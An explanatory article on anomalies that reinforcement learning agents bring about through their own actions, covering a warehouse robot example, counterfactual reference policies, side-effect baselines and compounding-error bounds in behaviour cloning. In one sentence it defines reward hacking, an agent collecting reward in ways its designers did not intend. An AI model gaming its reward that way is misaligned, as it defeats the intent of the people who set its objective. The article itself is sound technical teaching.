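# Anomalies that a reinforcement learning agent creates through its own actions

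## The warehouse shelf example and the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers use it to control robots, play games and fine-tune language models. After training, the program operates in surroundings that never quite match those it learned in, and its actions can make the mismatch worse. A self-generated anomaly is a situation that differs substantially from what the program encountered in training and that would not have occurred if the program had acted differently.

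*Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which someone has moved a shelf. A robot drives over the shelf, and goods fall off, block the robot's way and damage the robot. Müller and colleagues write only of "an agent" and never mention a warehouse, but a warehouse robot is the natural reading.

### Agent, state, action and the rest

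The agent is the part of the system that makes choices, here the robot's control program. A state is the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, where the shelves stand and what lies on the floor. An action is what the agent chooses to do in a state, such as turning left or driving ahead. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action, such as 1 for each crate it delivers. A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A transition is the step from one state to the next after an action.

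A Markov decision process is the mathematical model that joins these pieces. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy belongs to the agent rather than the process, so the same process can run under any policy.

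*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. When the robot searches with a high battery, the battery stays high with probability α and becomes low with probability 1 − α. Waiting doesn't change the battery level. A robot that starts with a high battery will therefore never reach the low state if it always waits, but it will eventually do so if it keeps searching, unless α is 1.

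A Markov state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. Engineers can describe a moved shelf in two ways, depending on what they include in the state. If the state includes every shelf's position, moving a shelf produces a new state and leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. If it includes only the robot's coordinates, the same action at the same coordinates now has a different result, so the transition probabilities appear to have changed. The robot's coordinates alone fail the Markov condition as soon as anyone can move a shelf.

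### How often each state occurs

The state visitation distribution records how often each state occurs when a given policy runs in a given environment. For a run of T steps it is the average, over all steps t, of the probability that the agent is in state s at step t:

$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

π stands for the policy and s_t for the state at step t. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) define this average in the same form in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Chen and colleagues use the term "occupancy distribution" and give later steps less weight in runs without a fixed end. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same plain average as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, but for state-action pairs, under the name "finite-horizon occupancy measure".

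An aisle of three cells in a row is enough to show how the policy affects this distribution. The robot starts in cell 1, each run lasts six steps, and every move succeeds. The table gives the share of steps that the robot spends in each cell under three policies.

| Policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle: go right from cell 1, left from cell 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Advance: go right from cells 1 and 2, stay in cell 3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
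| Faulty shuttle: as the shuttle, but from cell 2 go right one time in ten, and stay in cell 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The shuttling robot passes through cells 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, and the advancing robot through 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3. The aisle is the same in both runs, yet the advancing robot spends two thirds of its time in cell 3, which the shuttling robot never enters. The faulty shuttle errs in only one cell, and only one time in ten, but it still spends a tenth of its time in cell 3 over six steps. Over 20 steps the share rises to 0.35, because its rule never moves it out of that cell.

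The environment still limits which distributions over states a policy can produce. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) represents each policy as a point in the space of all such distributions, and notes that the dynamics can make some points unreachable and that several policies can share one point. In the aisle, for example, no policy can spend all six steps in cell 3, because the robot starts in cell 1. Two shuttling robots with opposite instructions for cell 3 have identical distributions, because neither ever gets there. Recordings of a shuttling robot therefore can't show what it would do in cell 3.

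Cell 3 is an unfamiliar state for a policy that learned from such recordings. A state is familiar if the training data cover it well, and otherwise unfamiliar, or out of distribution. Coverage is a matter of degree, and use of the terms varies. *DEEDEE* (2025), which presents a method for detecting such cases, applies "out-of-distribution" to whole environments. Müller and colleagues speak of familiar and unfamiliar contexts, where a context determines which states exist and how they follow one another. They divide contexts into normal and anomalous ones, and define a detector's task as finding a density function that gives every normal context a higher value than every anomalous one. This definition does not include the agent's actions, and it suits the moved shelf better than the goods on the floor. Single states are easier to work with in the shelf example.

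An unfamiliar state is not necessarily dangerous. A robot that has only seen grey floors is in an unfamiliar state when the floor is green, but it may still drive well. Müller and colleagues call it a common misconception that every anomaly is dangerous.

### Why an image classifier does not have this problem

Suppose a classifier sorts a pile of photographs into "aisle clear" and "aisle blocked", and gets one wrong. The mistake doesn't change which photograph comes next. Statisticians call such inputs independent and identically distributed, meaning that each comes from the same source regardless of what came before it. Most guarantees in statistical learning depend on this assumption. Ross and colleagues point out that it fails for an agent that acts, because the agent's choices affect what it observes next.

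The difference is how people use the network. When the same classifier is mounted on a robot and its outputs steer the wheels, it becomes part of a policy. If it wrongly labels an aisle clear, the robot may drive forward and take its next photograph of the underside of a shelf.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared methods for detecting anomalies on a simulated spacecraft that had to land. The experimenters could add sensor faults to a finished recording, but they ran the policy live for faults in the craft's actions or dynamics, because the states it visits depend on how it responds to the fault. A later paper, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), argues for examining the whole transition, meaning the state, the action and the next state together, because a single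 observation leaves out what the agent did to bring it about.

### The shelf in four steps

With these terms it is possible to go through the example and separate what came from outside from what the robot caused.

1. Someone moves the shelf. All of this comes from outside. It would have happened under any policy, or with the robot switched off. The state is now unfamiliar, though nothing has broken yet.

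2. The robot drives over the shelf. The shelf's position still comes from outside, but driving on is the policy's choice. Presumably this strip of floor was empty during training, and driving ahead was the right action there. Under a policy that stops in front of unexpected objects, the episode would have ended at this point with a late delivery.

3. Goods fall and block the way. Gravity and loose stacking belong to the environment, as part of its transition probabilities. The robot supplied the collision, and without it the goods would still be on the shelf. The robot is now in a second unfamiliar state, which its own action brought about.

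4. The goods damage the robot. This too follows from the collision. In a Markov decision process the motors and sensors of a robot usually count as part of the environment, as Sutton and Barto explain, because the agent cannot change them at will. Damage is then one more change in the agent's surroundings. If a wheel is bent, the command to drive straight produces a curve, and the policy, which learned on sound wheels, has to choose its next action from there.

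The first cause is external, but the growth is the robot's own doing. "Own doing" is meant causally and implies neither intention nor fault. The test is a comparison with what would have happened had the robot acted differently. The example is a mixed case, since the accident required both the moved shelf and a policy that made the robot drive on. An external cause is not always necessary. Nobody altered the aisle where the faulty shuttle went astray, and a small flaw in its policy was enough to take it to cell 3.

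### What kind of source the example comes from

Müller and colleagues give the shelf example in one sentence of their introduction and report no experiment on it. Their paper is a five-page agenda that contains the formal definition, a criticism of existing detection research and a list of features that future test problems should have. It appeared in the Blue Sky Ideas track of AAMAS 2022, a conference on autonomous agents. In the *Call for Blue Sky Ideas*, the organisers asked for visionary and even risky ideas and exempted them from the main track's "result-oriented standards". The shelf example is good support for the idea that such a chain of events is possible, but other evidence is needed to show how often learned policies start one or how far it runs.

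Mittag and colleagues cite Müller and colleagues in both of their 2026 papers for the view that anomalies mean something different once an agent acts in sequence, but they do not test the shelf example. In their experiments, they inject the anomaly themselves, and in the later paper they do so a third of the way through each run's maximum length. The policy's reactions may well add to the problem afterward, but the experiments do not measure their contribution separately.

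The physical consequences in the shelf example resemble what happens in some real warehouses. Stinson (2019), in *Floor Health Predictive Support for Highly Automated Distribution Centers*, an MIT master's thesis carried out with Amazon Robotics, describes warehouse floors on which thousands of low robots carry shelves to human pickers. Stinson does not present these robots as reinforcement learning agents, and the goods fall for a different reason than in the example, because the shelves are constantly in motion and only thin, flexible bands hold the stock in place. Robots run over the fallen products and stop working. Others drive through a spill and spread it around the floor, which eventually disables several more. Staff then have to close large areas before they can safely walk in, so the remaining robots take longer routes and congestion grows.

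To estimate how much faults reduce throughput (the rate at which products leave the floor), Stinson also replayed real fault patterns from four warehouses in a simulator and compared each run with one on a faultless floor. For one warehouse, Stinson scored each pattern by how much traffic the blocked cells normally carried, and this score had a correlation of 0.80 with the loss of throughput.

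## Which anomalies count as the agent's own doing

In the shelf example, the moved shelf counted as an external anomaly and the goods on the floor as the robot's own doing. The test was what would have happened had the robot acted differently, but the robot could have acted differently in many ways. It could have parked in front of the worker and kept the shelf from moving, so on a broad reading of the test even the moved shelf is its own doing. The test therefore has to specify one particular alternative.

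### A test with a stated reference

That alternative is the reference policy. An anomaly is self-generated, relative to the reference policy, if it occurs when the agent follows its own policy but would not have occurred had the agent followed the reference policy in otherwise identical circumstances. The circumstances include everything that doesn't depend on the agent. For example, the worker moves the same shelf at the same minute in both cases, and the goods sit on it just as loosely.

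Let u stand for these outside circumstances, and let A(π, u) equal 1 if anomaly A occurs when policy π runs under circumstances u, and 0 if it does not. The anomaly is self-generated in a particular run if

$$A(\pi, u) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad A(\pi_{\text{ref}}, u) = 0$$

A simulator can run both policies under the same u. Nobody can do that in a real warehouse, but engineers can still compare how often the anomaly occurs under each policy. The difference gives a lower limit on the probability of a self-generated anomaly:

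$$P\big(A(\pi,u)=1,\ A(\pi_{\text{ref}},u)=0\big) \;\ge\; P(A \mid \pi) - P(A \mid \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

It is only a lower limit because the reference policy may sometimes encounter the anomaly when the agent avoids it, and those cases shrink the difference.

Whether the faulty shuttle's entries into cell 3 of the three-cell aisle count as self-generated depends on the reference. Over six steps, the shuttle strays into cell 3 in 19% of runs, because it has a 10% chance of doing so on its first visit to cell 2 and, if it doesn't stray then, another 10% chance on its second visit. All of these cases are self-generated if the reference is the flawless shuttle, which never enters cell 3, but none are if the reference is the advancing robot, which always ends up there.

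Researchers who define harm have met the same difficulty. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) requires any question about harm to specify a default action or policy, which need not be "do nothing". When a doctor asks whether a treatment harmed a patient, for instance, the natural comparison may be with another treatment rather than with no treatment. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of utility, a number for how good the outcome is, and accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the right default and so about whether anyone was harmed. Likewise, two engineers can agree on every event in the warehouse and still disagree about whether the robot created the anomaly.

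### Standing still, an expert and the training-time policy

The table applies the test to four anomalies under three references. "Yes" means that the anomaly is self-generated.

| Anomaly | Standing still | A careful expert driver | The agent's policy when training ended, unchanged since |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker moves a shelf | No | No | No |
| Goods lie on the floor after the robot drives over the shelf | Yes | Yes | No |
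| An order takes the robot into a newly opened aisle | Yes | No | No |
| The robot never leaves its bay, and other robots queue behind it | No | Yes | No |

Standing still is the easiest reference to define, and research on side effects has explored it most thoroughly. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) reduced an agent's reward according to how far the current state had moved from a baseline state. They compared several baselines in small grid worlds.

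One baseline was the starting state. In a test set in a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent has to reach a goal square. With this baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt under two of the three distance measures, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change from the starting state. These agents scored 0 on a scale where 1 was the desired behaviour. When the baseline was instead the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, the agents left the dish alone and scored close to 1. Comparison with the start of the day is likewise a bad test for anomalies, since it would count the moved shelf as the robot's doing.

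Inaction is also a flawed baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash at the next bend and any coffee in it would spill anyway, so relative to inaction the agent isn't responsible for spilling it. They suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but add that it is hard to define in a way that works for every task. The same flaw affects the queue in the last row of the table, where the robot's inactivity is the problem, so a comparison with inactivity can't reveal it.

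The comparison also has to begin early enough. Krakovna and colleagues tested a baseline that branches off only one step back and replaces the agent's latest action with inaction. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks a few steps later. By the time it breaks, the comparison run branches off with the vase already on the belt, so the vase breaks in both runs and the comparison shows no difference. They corrected for this by projecting both runs forward from the moment of the action. In the warehouse, a comparison that starts after the collision has fallen goods in both runs, so the blocked aisle seems unrelated to the robot's actions. The comparison should start before the robot first departs from the reference and cover the whole run.

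Comparing an agent's actions with an expert's policy separates mistakes from ordinary work. The expert would also have driven into the newly opened aisle, so the unfamiliar surroundings there come from the order. An agent that learned by copying an expert already has a policy to compare against. Other agents may have no expert for comparison, and an agent that finds a better route than the expert's will be flagged even though it did nothing wrong.

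The policy at the end of training is nearly useless as a reference if the agent has stopped learning, because the agent and the reference are then the same and the test always returns "no". If the agent continues to learn after deployment, this reference identifies the anomalies that the later learning added. In the shelf example, the careful expert is the most useful reference because the aim is to find out what the robot's errors contributed.

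### Going astray, changing the world and damaging itself

An agent can create an anomaly by entering unfamiliar states while the world around it stays the same, as the faulty shuttle does when it enters cell 3. An agent can also change the world, as the robot does when it knocks goods into the aisle. Or it can damage its own sensors or moving parts, for example by knocking its camera out of alignment or bending a wheel.

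One way to tell these apart is to consider what would happen if someone carried the robot back to a familiar aisle. If the robot had merely gone astray, it would be in a familiar state again. If it had spilled goods, they would still be in the other aisle, where the next vehicle would encounter them. If it had bent a wheel, the damage would come with it and make even the familiar aisle unfamiliar. One collision can easily cause all three problems, and some of the changes may be irreversible.

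As with the moved shelf, the boundaries depend on what the engineers include in the state. If the state lists every box and wheel, a spill or a bent wheel is another state of a world with fixed rules. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) gives the general result that any decision process whose transition probabilities or rewards change over time is equivalent to one with fixed rules and a state that the agent only partly observes. In their construction, the hidden part of the state is time. Most robots have no complete list of boxes and wheels, so the distinction is still useful from the robot's point of view.

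### Active and passive change

Several research groups have drawn similar lines under other names. Khetarpal and colleagues review work on agents that keep learning while their environment changes, a condition known as non-stationarity, and ask what drives the change. They describe the environment as a succession of tasks, each of them a Markov decision process with fixed rules. Non-stationarity is passive if the agent's behaviour has no influence on which task comes next. The probability of the next task z′ then depends only on the current task z. It is active if the state s and the agent's action a also matter:

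$$\text{passive: } p(z' \mid z) \qquad\qquad \text{active: } p(z' \mid s, a, z)$$

Khetarpal and colleagues call a setting hybrid if the agent influences some of the change and other causes produce the rest. The shelf example is hybrid because a worker moves the shelf and the robot spills the goods. They consider hybrid settings the most representative of many real applications, but found that the clear majority of experiments in their field assumed passive change.

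This vocabulary makes the agent's causal role explicit, and it covers spilled goods and bent wheels. It does not cover the faulty shuttle, because no rule of the aisle changes when the robot enters cell 3. Most of the active cases in the review are also deliberate and useful. They involve agents that set their own goals, generate their own practice scenarios or train against opponents they have made. Müller and colleagues repeat the distinction, and their example of active change is also an agent that invents new goals, although the shelf example in their own paper would fit too.

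Active change can arise when the agent lacks information. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the term to an agent whose actions take effect late. If the agent ignores the commands it has already issued, the environment's behaviour seems to change. This change counts as active because the agent chose those commands. An engineer could remove this non-stationarity by adding the pending commands to the state.

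### Shift that the learner induces

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the broader term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. They contrast it with shift that would have happened "even if the learner were not present". For example, if a program learns to predict crashes from summer data and is then used on snowy roads, its inputs have shifted, but the program didn't cause the shift.

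The definition takes in all the cases above, including cell 3, and it carries no judgement. A good collision alarm makes collisions rarer and so changes its own data, as its designers hoped. Krueger and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning typically encourages such shift, since an agent earns reward by bringing about better states. (Their main subject is whether a learner has an incentive to change its own data.)

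The term is too broad to separate a spill from a delivery on its own, because almost any successful robot changes what it sees. Comparing what happens with what would have happened without the learner is also awkward for a robot. Without the robot, there would be an aisle with the goods still on the shelf, but no camera images to compare with the real ones.

### Shift as a change in the rules

The narrowest of these definitions comes from Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They split one step of interaction into five factors. With s for the state, o for the observation, a for the action, s′ for the next state and r for the reward, the joint probability is

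$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

A separate "generating function" produces each factor: the starting state, the observation, the executed action, the transition and the reward. The starting-state function operates only when an episode begins, and later states follow from the transitions. The executed-action function concerns how a machine implements the policy, for example with rounded numbers or on different hardware. Ordinary learning updates to the policy don't count as a change in that function.

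Under this definition, a distributional shift occurs only if at least one of the five functions changes. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule, which changes the scene at every step but causes no shift. If the obstacles start to move two cells per step or at random, that is a shift because the transition function has changed. When learning alone leads a policy to new states, Wibowo and colleagues class those states as consequences.

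The faulty shuttle's visits to cell 3 are therefore not a shift. The fallen goods aren't one either if the state includes their positions, because the physics of falling was the same before the collision. Damage fits the scheme more easily. A camera that points in a new direction changes the observation function, and a bent wheel changes the transition function unless the wheel's condition is part of the state.

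In return, the scheme makes researchers specify exactly what changed, and experiments by Wibowo and colleagues suggest that this matters. They trained three standard learning algorithms in a grid world, changed one function after 250 episodes and let learning continue. They scored adaptation from 0 to 1. DQN scored 0.84 when the obstacles began to move and 0.45 when the agent's starting positions changed. PPO did worse with the moving obstacles (0.39) than with the new starting positions (0.57). These are averages over only five runs, with wide variation in several conditions. The researchers also made every change themselves, so the scores are weak evidence about changes that an agent brings about.

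Wibowo and colleagues' definition of a shift excludes the mismatch between the states in an agent's training data and the states its policy later visits. They acknowledge this and leave the mismatch to future work. Their terminology therefore conflicts with that of many papers on learning from fixed datasets, which use "distributional shift" to mean that mismatch. The definition is useful for recording which rule changed, but it can't replace the counterfactual test, because it gives the same label to a wheel that the robot bent and a wheel that a forklift bent.

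### A list of warehouse hazards

The agent's own contribution is also easy to miss in a practical list. In *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that a trained policy returns an action in any situation, however different from its training. They propose tracing each disturbance to the part of the Markov decision process it alters. Their example is a driverless warehouse vehicle that must reach a destination without collisions.

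On a poster about this work, Haider and colleagues list seven potential hazards that were absent during training: interaction with workers, interaction with other robots, a changed warehouse layout, multiple goals, an unusual starting position, vehicle malfunctions and noisy sensors. They trace each one to one or two parts of the decision process. None of the seven comes from the vehicle's own driving. Malfunctions come closest, since a vehicle can break itself in a crash, but the poster gives no cause for them.

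The shelf example, which Müller and colleagues, including Haider, published a year later, begins with the changed layout. An engineer could use the hazard list's seven entries to prepare the vehicle for a moved shelf, but none of them covers goods that the vehicle itself knocked down.

### Hard cases

Suppose a second robot drives into the goods that the first one spilled. The goods would have been there whatever the second robot did, so for that robot the spill is a change from outside. The crash is its own doing if a careful expert would have stopped. But if one program steers the whole fleet, the fleet is the agent, and both the spill and the crash are self-generated. Applying the test therefore requires stating the agent as well as the reference. In the warehouses that Stinson studied, robots drove through spills and spread them, so a mess made by one vehicle was an outside change for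 the next.

The test works worse when two robots hit a shelf at the same moment and either collision alone would have brought the goods down. Removing just one robot would not have kept the goods from falling, so by this test, neither robot is responsible. Philosophers call this overdetermination. An engineer can avoid the problem by replacing both policies at once, which again treats the pair as one agent.

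Every wheel wears out, including an expert's, but a robot that keeps bumping into things wears its wheels out sooner, so it makes sense to ask whether the expert's wheels would also have been worn by the same date. If the robot's wheels are worn out in March and the expert's would still have been sound, the anomaly is self-generated, even if the expert would have had the same trouble in June. Any single bump may not have been enough to matter, which is a reason to compare whole policies rather than single actions.

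An agent can cause an anomaly without making a mistake. For example, a robot may empty a shelf because somebody ordered the goods. If its training included empty shelves, there is no anomaly. If it did not, the empty shelf is self-generated when the robot is compared with one that stands still, but not when it is compared with an expert who would have filled the same order. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar distinction between a vase that an agent breaks on its way across a room and the eggs it has to break for an omelette. In their method, the task's reward can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a little time does not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

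Exploration during training is the hardest case to classify because the set of familiar states is still growing. When an agent tries something new, it enters a state unlike anything in its data so far, and that state then becomes part of the data. Exploration is therefore meant to produce self-generated anomalies, and does so constantly, relative to the experience collected up to that point, but many of those states are no longer anomalous relative to the finished training data. This makes the term clearest for a deployed agent. During training, it is clear only if the point in training used for comparison is specified. A robot exploring a real warehouse can still knock down a shelf, whether or not the result is classified as an anomaly.

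Some related terms overlap with self-generated anomalies but are defined differently. A side effect is an unnecessary disruption that an agent causes while carrying out a task, whether or not the resulting state is unfamiliar to it. Reward hacking is collecting high reward in a way the agent's designers didn't intend, which an agent can do entirely within familiar states. In an adversarial attack, somebody deliberately manipulates the agent's inputs or surroundings to make it fail, so the initial cause is outside the agent even if its reactions make matters worse.

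## How small errors grow as an agent leaves familiar states

After one bad decision, the robot in the shelf example has to make its next decisions among fallen goods, where its training is of little use. If it errs more often there than in a clear aisle, each mistake makes later ones more likely. The total error can grow in proportion to the length of the run, with the square of the length, or exponentially.

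### Why the theory begins with copying an expert

Most of the mathematics comes from behaviour cloning, in which engineers train a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions without letting it act during training. The policy therefore trains only on states from the expert's behaviour, but the states it meets in deployment come from its own. If the environment stays the same, any difference between the two state visitation distributions must come from the policy's departures from the expert. A reinforcement learning agent usually collects at least some of its own data, so its training and deployment states are less clearly separated.

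*An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a program that learns to steer a car in a video game by predicting a person's steering angle from the picture on the screen. The program predicts nearly as well on pictures held back from training as on the training pictures, so it isn't overfitting. Yet when it steers, the car fails three or four times per lap, and more training data doesn't stop it from failing several times per lap. A slight steering error moves the car away from the middle of the road. The next picture then looks unlike most of the training pictures, so the next steering angle is likely to be worse.

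### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the run's length. Ross and colleagues restated the result a few months later in the form that most later work uses. A run lasts T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of the learner's policy π, and J(π\*) that of the expert's policy π\*. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits:

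$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\,P(\pi(s) \neq \pi^*(s))\,\big] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

A classifier that sorts T unrelated photographs with error rate ε makes Tε mistakes on average. The learner can do T times worse.

The proof is short if the expert always chooses the same action in the same state. Let ε_i be the learner's error probability at step i on the expert's states, so that the ε_i add up to Tε. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done and has met the same states. The probability that its first mistake comes at step i is therefore at most ε_i. Nobody knows how the learner will behave after that, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at each of the remaining T − i + 1 steps, including step i itself. Adding up over all possible times of the first mistake gives

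$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{T} (T-i+1)\,\varepsilon_i \;\le\; T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varepsilon_i \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

Some problems do reach this limit. *Behavioral Cloning* (Sokolov, 2018), a set of lecture slides, gives an example with three states. The expert starts in state 0, moves to state 1 and stays there. The learner does the same unless it makes an error on the first step, which happens with probability εT. The error takes it to state 2, where it chooses the wrong action every time. The expert spends only one of its T steps in state 0, so the learner's error rate on the expert's states is εT divided by T, which is ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner has a 10% chance of getting all 100 steps wrong, so it gets 10 steps wrong on average.

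The original theorem assumes that the learner errs at rate ε on the states the expert visits. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) misstates this condition, putting the learner's states in place of the expert's. A learner that erred at rate ε on the states it actually visits would make Tε mistakes by definition, so there would be no compounding of errors to explain.

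Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that does use the learner's own states. Let ε′ be the error rate there, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon'$$

If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If the wrong action brings down a shelf and blocks the only aisle, u can be as large as T, and the cost grows quadratically again. Even when the expert could recover, ε′ may be large if the learner has never seen a recovery. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which reduces ε′ by asking the expert for the right action in states the learner has reached.

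### A chain with two states

A chain with one familiar and one unfamiliar state is enough to see these rates of growth. The agent starts in the familiar state. At each step there, it errs with probability ε and moves to the unfamiliar state. From the unfamiliar state, it returns with probability r per step. A step is bad if the agent is in the unfamiliar state at the end of it. The probability p_t that step t is bad follows from the step before:

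$$p_t = (1-r)\,p_{t-1} + \varepsilon\,(1-p_{t-1}), \qquad p_0 = 0$$

If there is no way back (r = 0), p_t equals 1 − (1 − ε)^t, and the expected number of bad steps in a run is

$$B(T) = T - \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\Big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\Big]$$

The table gives the expected number of bad steps for ε = 0.001. The count for unrelated mistakes and the quadratic bound are on either side.

| Length of run T | Unrelated mistakes (Tε) | No way back | 10% chance of return per step | Bound (T²ε) |
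|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 1.9 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 9.8 | 1,000 |

If the agent has no way back, a run of 200 steps has almost four times as many bad steps as a run of 100. These short runs have about half as many bad steps as the bound allows, because a mistake that is equally likely at any step comes, on average, halfway through the run. In Sokolov's three-state example, the mistake always comes at the start. Growth has slowed by 1,000 steps, because the agent has gone astray in 63% of runs by then and the number of bad steps can't exceed the length of the run.

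A small chance of return greatly reduces the number of bad steps. Each stay in the unfamiliar state then lasts 10 steps on average, and the agent makes about one mistake in 1,000 steps, so it has about 10 bad steps. With no way back, even an agent ten times as accurate (ε = 0.0001) would have 48. The textbook chapter similarly says that T in the quadratic bound should stand for how long one mistake can keep having effects, which may be much shorter than the run.

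Sokolov works through a similar chain from a problem that Ross and colleagues credit to Kääriäinen, in which a program labels a sequence with zeros and ones, using its own previous label as a guide. A second error cancels the first, so at each step the chance of returning to correct labels equals the chance of leaving them. In short sequences, the expected number of wrong labels still grows with the square of the length, but with ε = 0.001 and 1,000 labels it is 284 rather than 368. In very long sequences, it approaches half of all labels.

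Both chains treat every unfamiliar state alike. A robot slightly out of its lane may have a good chance of returning at each step, but a robot wedged under a shelf has none. The average over many runs can therefore depend mostly on the rare mistakes the robot cannot undo.

### Whether the demonstrations cover the learner's mistakes

A learner's chance of getting back depends partly on whether the expert's recordings include anything like the states it has strayed into. Spencer and colleagues measure this with a density ratio. For each state, they divide how often the learner visits it by how often the expert does, and take the largest result:

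$$C = \max_s \frac{d_{\pi}(s)}{d_{\pi^*}(s)}$$

In the three-cell aisle, the faulty shuttle spent about 10% of a six-step run in cell 3. If the expert had spent 1% of its time there, the density ratio would be about 10. With the flawless shuttle as the expert, the ratio is infinite because that shuttle never entered cell 3.

Spencer and colleagues use the ratio to sort imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy, so with enough data it can reduce ε towards zero, leaving little error to compound. In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy exactly, so some error remains however much data it has, and its errors lead to states the expert never visited. Growth of order T²ε is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can consult the expert again.

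Between these lies what they call the Goldilocks regime. Some error remains, but the expert visits every state the learner reaches, if only rarely, so C is finite. The cost of plain behaviour cloning then satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min\big(T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon\big)$$

The first term comes from the bound with u. The learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, so if it errs at rate ε on the expert's states, it errs at a rate of at most Cε on the states it visits itself. With C = 10, u = 10, ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the extra cost is at most 100, compared with 1,000 from the quadratic bound. In runs shorter than 100 steps, the quadratic bound is lower.

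This guarantee disappears when the density ratio is infinite, but the agent can still do well. In the two-state chain with a 10% chance of return, the expert never enters the unfamiliar state, so C is infinite, yet the agent loses only about 10 steps in 1,000.

Spencer and colleagues illustrate the feedback with a car that learns from recordings of a human driver when to brake at a yellow light. One of the car's inputs is its own previous action. In the recordings, this input predicts the next action almost perfectly, since a driver who is braking usually goes on braking. When the car brakes by mistake, the mistake becomes its next input, and it keeps braking. At least where the learner can observe every relevant variable, Spencer and colleagues attribute such failures to its reliance on an input that predicts well in the recordings but whose distribution changes as soon as the learner's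 own errors feed into it. Earlier researchers had blamed the learner's confusion about what caused the expert's actions.

Spencer and colleagues also found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on the benchmarks then used to study the problem, if the policy was flexible enough. Those benchmarks belong to the easy regime, so high scores on them are poor evidence that errors won't compound elsewhere. For the Goldilocks regime, they propose a family of algorithms called ALICE, which uses a simulator to find out which states the learner visits and corrects for the difference between those states and the recorded ones. This reduces the growth in error to order Tε without querying the expert again.

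### What a set of demonstrations guarantees

The quadratic bound takes ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask instead how well a learner can do with n recorded runs of the expert. Suppose the total reward in a run lies between 0 and R, and the learner chooses from a finite set of |Π| policies that includes the expert's. The standard analysis scores each wrong prediction as 1 and each right one as 0. Apart from constants and a term for the desired confidence, it limits the learner's shortfall in reward to

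$$\frac{R\,T\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T, and the shortfall can grow with T².

Foster and colleagues show that a different training objective does better. Logarithmic loss, or log-loss, penalises the learner by −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the action the expert took. The penalty is near 0 when the learner was confident and right, and very large when it had thought the expert's action almost impossible. With log-loss, the limit for an expert that always acts the same way in the same state becomes

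$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

The new limit depends on the length of the run only through R. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recorded runs of 1,000 steps each and a reward of up to 1 per step, the new limit is about 14, leaving constants aside. The older limit is about 13,800, which is useless because a run can earn at most 1,000.

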